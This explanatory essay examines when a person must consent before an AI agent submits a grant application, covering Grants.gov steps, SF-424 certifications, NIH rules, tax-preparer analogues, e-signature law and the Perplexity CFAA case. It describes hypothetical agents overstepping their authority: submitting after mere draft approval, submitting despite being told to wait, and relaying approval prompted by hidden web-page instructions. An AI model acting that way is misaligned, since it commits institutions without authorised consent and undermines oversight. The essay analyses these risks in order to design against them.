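# Human consent before an AI agent submits a grant application or other consequential form

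## What the agent does with a form, and what is left to the person

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking, typing or calling other programs. Many of the tasks people give agents end in a form, such as a job application, an insurance claim, a tax return or a request for research money. The agent can find the form, fill it in and attach the documents. Often it could also submit the form, but many developers and institutions require a person to agree first. Obtaining that consent involves software design, including how the program waits for an answer, as well as law and office procedure, including whose answer counts and what the applicant has signed.

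Suppose a university laboratory wants a US federal grant. The call for applications is on Grants.gov, the government's grants portal, where a team assembles its forms in a shared online area called Workspace. On Monday, the head of the laboratory asks her agent to prepare an application due on Friday. She is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. (This is different from a "principal investigator", which is usually the title of the researcher who leads a funded project.) By Friday, the principal is arguably the university, because the university will be the applicant, not the laboratory.

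### What agents can do on signed-in websites

The laboratory's request is not unusual for products on the market at the end of 2026. Google's auto browse feature lets its Gemini model act on web pages in the Chrome browser. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*, a Free Press Journal column about the feature's arrival for paying subscribers in India, reports that filling out a long form is one of Google's examples of its use. The columnist found auto browse useful for tedious chores where mistakes are easy to fix, but pressed the pay button personally.

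On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan would get them worldwide. OpenAI counts more than 100 million paying ChatGPT subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*, but that figure does not measure how many of them use a dot.

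A dot can also log in to websites with the user's saved passwords. The user approves the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Approving the login therefore does little to limit what the agent does next. On a grants portal, it might read a draft or submit one, depending on the account's permissions.

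Anthropic's Claude Duet also has its own browser, but far fewer people can use it. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes a research preview with a waitlist for US subscribers. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) includes a statement from Anthropic that it designed Duet to ask before it "signs a document" or takes certain other actions.

None of this guarantees that the agent fills in the form correctly. In early September, a few weeks before the launch of dots, Hale (2026) reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents were still not great at browsing on their own. Form-filling is hard to test because a realistic test sends real forms to real recipients. Most earlier tests on live websites avoided this problem by only asking the agent to look things up. *ClawBench* (2026) has agents work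 through 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, with their logins, validation rules and defences against bots, and blocks the final request just before it would take effect. Stopping there keeps as much of the task as possible intact, and it is also where people who ask for human consent want the agent to stop.

### The application, step by step

The table lists the steps in the laboratory's application, from the search to the signature. The middle column shows who is affected if the agent gets a step wrong.

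| Step | Who is affected | Can the team undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the call | The laboratory | Yes, by searching again |
| Check eligibility | The laboratory, and the research office if it starts work on a hopeless bid | Yes, apart from the lost days |
| Draft the text | The laboratory, and colleagues whose work the text describes | Yes, by editing |
| Fill in the fields | Everyone who shares the workspace | Yes, though someone may have to retype overwritten work |
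| Attach the budget | The laboratory, and staff whose salaries the budget lists | Yes, by replacing the file |
| Run the portal's validation | Nobody outside the team | There is nothing to undo |
| Notify the person who signs | That person and the research office | No, but a second message can correct the first |
| Sign and submit | The university, the funding agency and everyone the application names | Only by sending a further application, while the call is open |

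Like a person, the agent starts with the Grants.gov listing. According to slides from the Federal Depository Library Program (FDLP), the listing includes the full announcement and a read-only preview of the forms, so the agent can read what the agency wants before anyone opens an application. An older Grants.gov overview, *Apply for Grants*, tells applicants to settle eligibility and registration at this stage. Registration is also needed at the end, because the submit button stays inactive unless the university has a current entry in SAM, the government's register of organisations that seek its awards.

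When someone clicks "Apply", the portal creates a workspace where the agent's work can affect other people's. According to the Grants.gov guide *WORKSPACE BASIC*, registered participants can complete web forms in the workspace, while unregistered colleagues can only fill in PDF forms that someone shares with them. An agent that fills in the web forms is presumably using a participant's account. Its entries reach the shared copy each time it saves a form, and Grants.gov recommends in *WORKSPACE ADVANCED* that whoever is completing a form lock it so that nobody else overwrites the work. A team can also reuse forms from earlier workspaces, as a tutorial from Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI) points out. This saves the agent typing, but it can easily carry last year's salaries into this year's budget.

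Some required forms have no fields to fill in. The applicant must still download or open them to acknowledge having read them, according to training slides from the University of Puerto Rico at Mayagüez (UPRM, 2019). If the rule works as the slides describe, an agent could satisfy it by opening the form, and the acknowledgement would stand even though no person had seen the form.

The same slides remind applicants to preview the complete application, including attachments, and check that every attached file is the latest version. The advice predates agents but still matters when an agent fills in the form, because the agency will judge the payload, meaning the exact field values and attachments that the recipient receives. In the laboratory's case, the payload includes the total in the budget form, the PDF that justifies it, and the abstract as the agent shortened it to fit the field. The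 draft that the agent showed the head of the laboratory on Wednesday is not part of the payload, although most of its sentences may appear there.

Validation is of limited help here. The portal checks some fields automatically and others when a participant clicks "Check Application", and a form that gets through has the status "Passed". Such checks can catch an empty field, but not a technician's salary that differs from the one the laboratory agreed on.

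Once every form has passed, the workspace's owner can click "Complete and Notify AOR". The AOR, or Authorized Organization Representative, is the person an organisation has empowered to sign and submit applications for it. The representative can submit at any time after the forms have passed, even without this notice. Universities add their own steps. At the University of Maine, research office staff review the proposal against the sponsor's and the university's rules, send it to the representative for approval, and then submit it themselves. So the university already separates the decision to submit from the act of submitting, even with no AI agent involved.

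The last button is labeled "Sign and Submit". It works only for an account with the representative's role, and only while the call is open. An agent signed in through a junior researcher's account could at most notify the representative. An agent signed in through the representative's account could press the button itself, because the portal grants that power to a role and has no obvious way to tell whether a person or an agent is using the account.

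Two prompts can follow the click. If a colleague still has a form locked, the portal warns the user, and "Continue" removes every lock in the workspace, including one on a budget that somebody is still correcting. In a final window, the user must then answer yes or no to whether this is a changed or corrected version of an earlier application. Submission then sends the completed form to its recipient and makes it the applicant's statement. The team gets a tracking number. If it finds a mistake an hour later, the agency already has the first version, but the team can send a corrected application, linked to the first by that number, if the call is still open.

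### Instruction, approval and consent

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person allows or refuses it. The laboratory could put one at "Sign and Submit", so that the agent prepares everything and then waits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that turns a model into a working agent, describes three common arrangements. The agent may pause before each consequential action, act first and show the result for review, or run freely until a warning sign, such as an irreversible operation, makes it halt. Review afterwards suits a draft, which the head of the laboratory can still correct, but it does little for a submission, because the agency already has the application.

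A gate is also different from an agent's own decision to ask a question. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing an expense claim when the system flags a hotel charge. The agent does not know the nightly limit, so it might pause and ask whether to look up the company's policy. This is helpful, but it depends on the model noticing that it lacks something, and an agent that is confident about the wrong budget would not ask.

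A person can give an agent two kinds of permission, and the buttons in Anthropic's browser extension illustrate both. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, "Allow this action" covers a single action, after which the agent must ask again. This is per-action consent, which is a person's approval of one specified action, given just before it happens and valid for that action only. For the laboratory, it would be the representative's approval to send this application, with this payload, on Friday afternoon. The other button, "Always allow actions on this site", gives standing permission, which is approval given in advance for every action of a described kind, until it expires or someone revokes it. If the laboratory gave standing permission for the grants portal in March, that permission could still cover an October application that nobody had thought of in March. Even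 with standing permission, the extension asks before a few protected actions, such as downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information, but pressing a submit button is not one of them.

Much of the confusion about consent comes from treating three different messages as one. On Monday the head of the laboratory writes, "Apply for this grant for us." This instructs the agent to do the task, but there is no application yet for anyone to agree to. On Wednesday she reads the project description and answers, "Looks good," which approves the draft she has just read. Consent to send, if she gives it, comes on Friday, when she agrees that the agent should submit this specific application to this agency now.

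Between Wednesday and Friday, the agent cuts the abstract to length, picks one of two budget files with similar names, and ticks boxes that were never in the draft. The question about a corrected application appears only after someone clicks "Sign and Submit", so no earlier reading of the draft could have covered the answer. The head of the laboratory can give the instruction and approve the science, but she can give the university's consent to submit only if she is also an authorized representative. If the agent takes her "Looks good" as permission and sends the application, it overreaches, meaning that it goes beyond what its principal asked for.

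The line between the agent's work and the person's is not always this clear in practice. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Duet requires explicit consent before it shares private details such as health or financial information, but that the user's instruction to send them can count as that consent. This seems reasonable for a short message such as "send my dentist the insurance number", which specifies the content and the recipient and leaves little else to agree to. But "Apply for this grant for us" specifies neither the budget nor the promises that go with it, and the agent will settle dozens of such details itself.

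People who want to keep the last step for a person usually give four reasons. First, the form binds someone, often through a certification, in which the signer vouches for the form's contents or promises to meet conditions, with penalties if the statement is false. Second, a submitted form is hard to take back. Third, the agent may be wrong, or a third party may have misled it, for instance with instructions hidden in a web page. Fourth, whoever receives the form wants a person to be accountable for it, for instance if a grant agency has questions two years into the grant.

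## What submitting a grant application commits the applicant to

When the university's representative clicks "Sign and Submit", Grants.gov signs and sends the application. The standard application form for US federal assistance, the SF-424, ends with item 21, which holds the representative's name, signature and date. The portal fills in the signature and date upon submission, according to its current instructions for the form, *SF424 4 0 V4.0 Instructions*. The same click can sign other forms in the package. For example, the portal also signs the SF-424B, a set of promises called assurances, upon submission, according to *SF424B V1.1 Instructions*. The agent can prepare almost everything else in advance, but these forms remain unsigned until the application is submitted.

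### What the signature certifies

The certification in item 21 is one short paragraph. FormsWorkflow, a website that distributes forms, has a 2022 copy with the full text, and the Appraisal Subcommittee's *Application for Federal Assistance SF-424* (2023) opens the paragraph with the same words. The current instructions, which run until March 2029, still put the representative's signature at item 21 but do not reprint the certification. In the 2022 text, the signer does four things:

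- certifies the statements in a separate list of certifications
- certifies that the application's own statements are "true, complete and accurate to the best of my knowledge"
- provides the required assurances and agrees to comply with the terms of any award the applicant accepts
- acknowledges that false, fictitious or fraudulent statements or claims may lead to criminal, civil or administrative penalties

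Next to this paragraph is a box marked "I AGREE". Applicants must tick it in the version for people who apply without an organisation, according to *SF424 Individual V1.1 Instructions*. An agent told to complete every required field would presumably tick it. The form does not include the list of certifications and assurances. Applicants have to look for it in the funding announcement or the agency's instructions, which may only give a web address. An agent or person who reads only the form therefore misses much of what the signer promises.

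The 2022 copy and the instructions for individuals both cite "Title 218, Section 1001" of the US Code, a misprint for Title 18, where section 1001 makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. The government's questionnaire for security clearances cites the same law and, as quoted by ClearanceJobs, states that knowingly falsifying or concealing a material fact is a felony, with a possible fine and up to five years in prison. The word "knowingly" matters when an agent filled in the form. If the agent attached the wrong one of two budget files and the representative didn't know, the application contains a false statement, but it is hard to see how the representative committed a crime, since they vouched for it only to the best of their knowledge. That would change if the representative noticed the wrong total and submitted the application anyway.

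The False Claims Act is a civil law about money that the government pays out. According to Mondaq's *New NIH Certification Requirement May Pose Increased FCA Risk*, a defendant can be liable for a false certification only if it knowingly made a false claim of compliance with a legal requirement while seeking a government payment, and knew that the requirement was material to the government's decision to pay. A rejected application leads to no payment, so the Act is mainly a risk for successful applications. The Act defines "knowingly" to include reckless disregard of the truth, so not having checked the application is probably a weaker defence here than under section 1001. A research office that let agents submit unchecked applications could meet that definition.

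The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute settled a False Claims Act case that dealt partly with its grant applications. According to JD Supra's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant*, the Department of Justice contended that Dana-Farber had falsely certified compliance with grant terms, spent grant money on unallowable expenses, and obtained grants through false and misleading statements. Dana-Farber admitted that a supervising researcher had not adequately overseen colleagues whose publications contained misrepresented or duplicated images and data. The case involved researchers' conduct, not software, but the institution had to answer for work that its signing official had presumably neither done nor supervised. An agent's errors would put a university in much the same position.

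Some promises concern particular people. Suppose the laboratory is applying to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which uses a research version of the form, the SF-424 (R&R). MIT's *NIH Research Security Training and Disclosures* explains that by signing the cover page, the representative also makes a certification under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 about everyone listed as senior or key personnel. These people also sign their own statements. One example is Florida State University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program Certification* (2026), which has them declare that they are not party to certain foreign recruitment programmes and warns of liability under section 1001 and the False Claims Act. If the agent copies last year's personnel list into this year's form, then by clicking, the representative vouches for everyone on that list, including a colleague who left in the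 spring.

### Who can make these promises

The head of a laboratory cannot make commitments on the university's behalf. UMBC's *Wait…It's Not MY Grant?* reminds researchers that NIH makes most of its awards to institutions, even when the idea came from one investigator. The *SF424 4 0 V4.0 Instructions* require the applicant to keep a copy of its governing body's authorization for the representative to sign, and some agencies ask for a copy with the application. An AI agent using the representative's account has no such authorization. Whether its click would still count as the representative's signature depends on electronic-signature law and the law of agency.

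NIH also expects the representative to make sure that the materials are the investigator's original work and that nobody else has used them in a similar application. By signing, the representative also certifies that the organisation will comply with all the assurances and certifications the application refers to. This is a lot to ask of an administrator who may sign for hundreds of researchers and cannot easily tell whether technical text is the investigator's own.

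NIH therefore also requires the university to obtain a signed and dated assurance from the investigator before submitting each application. Georgia Tech's *eRouting Addendum for NIH Grant Applications* (2026) quotes the rule and supplies a form for it. The investigator certifies that the information is true, complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge, acknowledges the penalties, and accepts responsibility for the scientific conduct of the project. Each principal investigator must sign, but co-investigators do not have to. The signature used to be part of the application itself, but an NIH notice cited in CSU Channel Islands' *PHS NIH Compliance Certification* moved it to the university's files, where officials can ask to see it.

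This is close to per-action consent, since the university needs a new signature and date for each application. It is weaker in that Georgia Tech's form identifies the application by its title and submission date, so the signed assurance would look the same if the agent changed the budget afterwards.

Universities usually also restrict who can submit the application. At the University of Utah, as at Maine, the research office reviews and submits it. Investigators must email the finished package to a sponsored projects officer at least five business days before the deadline, and neither they nor other staff can submit to Grants.gov, according to the university's *Complete the Proposal Submission Process*.

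NIH's software makes the same split for prior-approval requests, which grant holders use to ask permission to change a funded project. NIH's *Submitting or Deleting a Request* describes a "Route" button that investigators use to pass the request to their organisation's signing official, NIH's name for the authorized representative in its own system. Only that official has a "Submit" button, and clicking it opens a window that reads, "Are you sure you wish to submit to Agency?" For applications, the role on the Grants.gov account restricts who can submit, and university rules like Utah's reinforce that restriction.

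Some funders don't need an institution's signature. UC San Diego's Academic Senate awards grants to the university's own faculty, and its *Approval Workflow* lets another employee, the preparer, fill in the application. After submitting it, the preparer can no longer edit it. The applicant can then send it back as many times as necessary before approving it. An agent with its own account would fit easily into the preparer's role. But when applicants prepare their own applications, the system treats submission as approval, so an application that an agent submitted from the applicant's account would count as approved even if no person had approved it.

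### NIH's rules on AI-written applications

NIH also restricts how much of an application AI may write, even if a person submits it. Its 2025 policy, NOT-OD-25-132, applies to applications for the receipt date of 25 September 2025 and later. In the official notice, NIH (2025) states that it will not regard an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), a shorter announcement for researchers, adds that NIH will not consider such applications. Both allow AI to help with limited aspects of the preparation, but neither defines "substantially". Presumably an agent may trim an abstract to fit a field but may not write the research plan from the one-line instruction "Apply for this grant for us".

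If NIH detects AI-written text after making an award, it may refer the matter to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles research misconduct. It can also disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or terminate the grant. For this reason, some universities ask the investigator to vouch for the authorship before the application reaches the signing official. At the University of California, San Francisco, *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires investigators to certify that the final application contains their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section.

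The notice has no rule about software operating the portal. An investigator who wrote every word could let an agent fill in the forms and submit them without breaking the AI policy, though this might break the rules on who signs. An investigator who had an agent write everything would break the policy even if they approved and submitted the application themselves.

### The yearly cap, and what it does to volume

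Under the same notice, NIH will accept at most six applications from one investigator per calendar year. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count, while training grants and conference grants are exempt. NIH set the limit because it had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, and it was worried about the strain on reviewers. Only 1.3% of applicants had submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH.

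NIH assigns an application to a year by the date of the advisory council meeting at which it schedules the application for review, not by the submission date, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), a memo to research administrators. Applications for the September 2025 receipt date therefore counted towards 2026, as Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) confirms. An agent that counts applications by submission date would get the number wrong every autumn.

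NIH has since made both rules more permanent. In March 2026 it added a section on submission limits and another on the use of AI to its Grants Policy Statement, a standard condition of its awards, according to NIH (2026). Small businesses now have a limit as well. A law signed in April 2026 required one, and NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026) sets it at nine applications per firm per fiscal year, across the whole Department of Health and Human Services. A further proposal from June, in NIH's *Request for Information* (2026), would cap the number of research grants an investigator can lead at once, which is a separate matter from how many they apply for. (Anyone looking for later changes should know that since October NIH documents call AI "Super Intelligence", under an executive order that NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) implements.)

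The total number of applications has kept rising despite the cap. NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 council, after the cap took effect. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that by September more than 35,000 were under review for January 2027, with the small-business deadlines still to come. Review panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications in most meetings, compared with about half normally. NIH does not blame AI for the increase, and it first shortened its reviews to catch up on meetings missed during the 2025 lapse in government funding. The figures do show that a cap of six does little to restrain the total when most investigators submit far fewer. If investigators who used to submit one application a year each submitted two, their total would double without anyone exceeding the cap.

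For a long time, the work of writing an application limited how many were submitted. An investigator who needs weeks for each one will not send forty. Agents remove much of that work, and I doubt that requiring a human click would do much to restore the limit. At two minutes per approval, a person could approve forty applications in 80 minutes.

A cap on submissions slows an agent better than a confirmation click does, because it holds even if nobody is watching the agent. A research office that reads every package also slows submissions, but the delay comes from the reading rather than the click.

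NIH's cap limits an investigator to six applications a year, but it doesn't replace a person's consent, because it doesn't ensure that any of those applications has the right budget. The cap is also a good reason to want consent before an agent submits one. A stray application, which was mostly an embarrassment before 2025, can now use up a sixth of the year's allowance.

### How far a team can take an application back

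Applicants learn of some errors quickly. Grants.gov may reject an application if its scan finds a virus or an incorrectly completed field, and the agency may then report further errors, such as a missing component or too many pages. The University of Utah says that its sponsored projects officer receives these messages and that NIH also emails the investigator. The team has to correct the errors by the deadline. If the laboratory's agent monitors the investigator's inbox, it might respond to such an email by preparing and submitting a corrected version. That would be a new submission with a new signature, which per-action consent to the first submission does not cover.

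A wrong salary in a correctly completed field triggers no such message, so somebody on the team has to notice it before the call closes. If the laboratory finds the mistake on Friday afternoon, it can probably still send a correction, provided that the representative is at work. By Monday the call has closed, and the *SF424 4 0 V4.0 Instructions* allow applicants to use the form for changes only if the agency requests them.

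The team could also withdraw the application, but this does not necessarily restore the investigator's allowance. According to the University of Maryland, Baltimore, an application counts towards the six once it passes NIH's administrative check before peer review, and it still counts if the applicant withdraws it after peer review. Withdrawing before the administrative check is complete should therefore preserve the allowance, though the laboratory would still miss the round. If the application goes through review and fails because of the wrong budget, the team can revise and resubmit it, but the resubmission also counts. One badly chosen attachment could then use up two of the six applications, as well as the time of the three reviewers who write critiques of each application.

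An error can also use up a colleague's allowance. The cap counts applications that list someone as a principal investigator, alone or with others, but not those that list them as a co-investigator. If the agent selects principal investigator instead of co-investigator in the form's "role" field for a collaborator at another university, and nobody notices before the review, that collaborator has one fewer application left for the year. Georgia Tech's rule that every principal investigator must sign would give the collaborator a chance to object, but only if the university collects signatures from everyone the agent listed as a principal investigator on the form.

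## Whose act it is when an agent prepares or sends the form

The law had rules for people who fill in forms for others long before AI agents existed. These rules differ in how much a helper may do alone. A US tax preparer who signs electronically for a client needs a new authorization for each return, while someone who applies for food benefits on a household's behalf may need only one written appointment.

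### Tax preparers and benefits representatives

A taxpayer who files electronically through a preparer signs with a five-digit personal identification number (PIN). If the taxpayer isn't there to type it, the firm that transmits the return can do so, but it must have their signature on Form 8879 before it enters the PIN or transmits the return. The draft December 2026 revision of the form, from the US tax authority (the IRS), has the taxpayer declare under penalty of perjury that they have examined a copy of the return and that it is true, correct and complete. The form also shows five figures from the return, including the total tax and the refund. If the return changes, the firm must give the taxpayer a corrected copy.

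The taxpayer has to consent, but doesn't have to submit the return or even choose the PIN. In its answers to preparers' questions, the IRS allows tax software to generate the PIN if the taxpayer agrees, and a firm may use the same PIN for several clients. A client can also give the PIN over the phone, but the firm still needs the signed form before it transmits anything. Similarly, an agent that can log in to Grants.gov with the authorized representative's saved password doesn't necessarily have permission to use it to submit an application.

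The IRS has stricter rules about who consents to a tax return than about who types it. On a joint return, one spouse cannot choose and enter the PIN for the other, even though the return covers both of them. Clients who sign Form 8879 electronically must use software that verifies their identity, and the firm must record their name, social security number, address and date of birth for that check. The firm sends the signed form to the IRS only on request, but keeps it for three years and can produce it if a client later denies having agreed.

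Form 8879 is close to per-action consent because it covers one return and shows some of its contents, though it can't ensure that the client reads the rest. If the client also uses the form to let the Treasury withdraw the tax from their bank account, that permission can last longer. To end it, the client must contact the Treasury's financial agent, and to revoke a payment, they must do so at least two business days before the payment date.

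A power of attorney gives a helper wider authority. On Form 2848, a taxpayer appoints a representative who can inspect confidential tax information and sign agreements with the IRS, according to the form's instructions from the IRS (2018). Signing the tax return is an additional act that the taxpayer must specifically authorize, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 2848* (2021). Even then, according to The Tax Adviser's *Power of attorney and declaration of representative*, the representative may sign only if the taxpayer can't because of disease or injury, an absence from the United States of at least 60 days before the return is due, or another good cause for which the IRS has given permission. A taxpayer who is merely busy would have to persuade the IRS that this is a good cause.

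The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps US households buy food, gives helpers more freedom. In New Jersey, a household can designate in writing an authorized representative, who must be an adult and know enough about the household's circumstances. In Massachusetts, the representative can sign the application, receive notices and report changes, according to Mass Legal Services' *What is an Authorized Representative?*. This is standing permission, since the household doesn't have to sign again for each act. The household can still limit or end that permission. In Missouri, it can let the representative apply for benefits, access them, or both, according to the Missouri Department of Social Services. In Connecticut, it can end the appointment at any time by written notice, according to the State of Connecticut's *Authorized Representatives (A-Rep) and Authorized Shoppers*.

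This can work partly because the representative is a person whom the state can hold to account. If a representative gives false information, Mississippi can disqualify them for up to a year. It can also limit how many households one person represents, to prevent abuse. The household generally has to repay any excess benefits caused by its representative's errors, so it has a reason to choose carefully.

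An AI agent does not fit these rules well. It is not an adult, and disqualifying it for a year would achieve little if the household could switch to another product the same day. A single product could also represent thousands of households, so if it misread a question about income, the error might appear in all their applications. The same mistake by a relative helping with one application would affect only one household.

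### How the law attributes a program's act to a person

In ordinary legal usage, an agent is a person or organisation with authority to act for someone else, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The question for the laboratory is therefore who was using the AI agent when it clicked "Sign and Submit".

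The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, covers many electronic transactions. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this in any manner, such as by showing how well a security procedure identifies the user. The official comments include what a person's "electronic agent" does among that person's acts. In one example, a company's computer orders goods when stock runs low and puts the company's name on the order. The order is the company's even though nobody there approves it individually.

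Section 14 applies the same idea to contracts. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The drafters had programs with preset rules in mind, though in their comments they anticipated autonomous software and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. It is not obvious how a court would treat an agent that interprets "Apply for this grant for us" in a way its user did not expect.

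Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, no one may reject a contract solely because a program helped to form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind (15 U.S.C. 7001(h)). Whether the action is attributable depends on other law.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), addresses the question more directly, but it has legal force only where a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

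Under the model law, the other party also can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If the laboratory's agent orders 400 freezers instead of four, a supplier that knows the laboratory has two rooms might be unable to enforce the order. This rule would help less with a grant application, even if the model law covered one, because a reviewer who sees a plausible but wrong salary has no reason to suspect a mistake.

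These rules deal mainly with commerce and do not fit a federal grant application well. E-SIGN's definition of a transaction covers business, consumer and commercial affairs but does not mention governmental ones. UETA's definition includes governmental affairs, but UETA is state law and applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically.

The Government Paperwork Elimination Act of 1998 is closer to the laboratory's situation because it covers electronic filings with federal agencies. It defines an electronic signature as a method that identifies and authenticates a particular person as the source of a message and indicates that person's approval of its contents. A click from the representative's account meets the first requirement reasonably well, since the portal has a record of whose account it is. Whether the click also indicates approval depends on what the representative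 knew and told the agent.

### When an application counts without a click

Suppose the representative reads the finished application at noon on Friday, tells the agent to submit it once every form passes the portal's checks, and leaves for the weekend. The agent submits it at four. The representative didn't click anything, but the university would have trouble arguing that the application isn't its own, because the representative had approved the contents and used the agent to send them.

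The case is harder if the representative told the agent to wait and it submitted anyway. The university could argue that nobody with authority had approved the contents. The funding agency could reply that the application came from the right account, with no sign of a problem, and that the university had chosen to give software access to that account. The university's position is even weaker if its research office discovers the submission and says nothing because the application looks good. In agency law, a principal who later accepts a person's unauthorized act ratifies it, and a court might well treat an AI agent's submission the same way.

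The university therefore can't assume that an application is void because no one clicked to approve it. An approval gate helps the university avoid that dispute by stopping the agent before the agency receives anything. For many transactions this is the gate's main legal value, since no rule requires a click at that moment for the transaction to be valid.

Some recipients do require a person's own signature, and then the principal's permission to the agent may not be enough. With Form 8879, for example, the taxpayer can let software generate the PIN but must personally sign the form that authorizes its use. The US Patent and Trademark Office is stricter. Its rules require the person who signs a document to insert their own signature, and its 2024 guidance on AI tools confirms that a tool cannot sign for them. If an inventor told an agent to sign a declaration, the filing could be defective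 even though the inventor had authorized the signature. The assurance that NIH requires investigators to give their university also needs a person's signature.

An agent can't tell from the signature box alone which of these rules applies. On the SF-424, the portal fills in the signature after the click, so the agent has nothing to sign. On another form, the box might look like any other text field, and the recipient may regard it as forgery if an agent types the applicant's name there. The form's instructions usually settle this, so the agent should read them before it gets to the box.

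### From the laboratory to the university

The laboratory's application involves more people than the one user and one agent assumed in most discussions of consent. Each person can give an agent only the authority they have. The head of the laboratory can't commit the university, so she can't authorize an agent to do it either.

Even a well-built gate can ask the wrong person for consent. Suppose the agent reaches "Sign and Submit", pauses, and asks the head of the laboratory whether to go ahead. She reads everything carefully and clicks "Allow". The agent now has its user's consent for this action, but not the university's, which only its representative can give. The portal will stop the submission here unless the agent can also use the representative's account.

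The representative's authority has limits too. The University of Maine's procedure shows that a representative can approve an application and let office staff submit it, but that doesn't mean the representative can hand the decision to software. On IRS Form 2848, a taxpayer must specifically authorize a representative to substitute or add representatives. The document that appoints a university's representatives could similarly state whether they may let an agent submit applications and whose approval is needed.

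An approval can be misread if the research office has its own agent. On Friday afternoon, the laboratory's agent sends the office's agent the finished package with the message, "The user approved. Please submit." Here "the user" is the head of the laboratory, but the office's agent works for the office and might take it to mean the representative. Both agents could follow their instructions faithfully and still submit an application the representative has never seen.

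The message is also unclear about what the user approved. The laboratory's agent may be referring to Wednesday's "Looks good", which covered only the draft. It may have inferred approval because nobody objected. A hidden instruction on a web page may have caused it to write the sentence. The message would read the same in each case, so the office's agent can't tell from it whether anyone consented to this application.

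A tax preparer who hears from one spouse that the other agrees to the return still needs the other's signature. The office's agent should likewise treat a relayed approval as a claim it has to check. It could ask the representative directly or look for the approval in a record that the laboratory's agent can read but not write to. Such a record would help in a later dispute, since UETA lets a party use a security procedure to prove whose act something was. A log that the agent wrote about itself would be much weaker evidence.

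Even a reliable agent can leave out a condition, such as "if the budget is final", each time it summarises a conversation for another agent. A short chain with one direct question to the representative avoids most of these losses. It also adds little work, because the representative has to look at the application anyway.

### The user's permission and the website's

Even if the right person has consented, the website's owner may not want the agent there. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is the main US test of this issue. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, look at products and start a purchase. Amazon sued in November 2025, after telling Perplexity to stop. Amazon complained, among other things, that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon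 Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. A plaintiff must show, among other things, that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have consented to it by voluntarily sharing their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

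A federal judge in California agreed with Amazon in March 2026 and temporarily barred Comet's assistant from its store. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

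The court decided that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). This resembles UETA's approach, though the court was interpreting a different kind of law. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

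The decision depended heavily on how Perplexity's assistant reached Amazon. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the browser on the customer's own computer communicated with Amazon, while the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on where to click. On the facts before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. An agent that has its own computer in the cloud, as OpenAI's dots do, instead sends requests to the website from the developer's machines, so a court could reasonably decide that the developer is the one gaining access.

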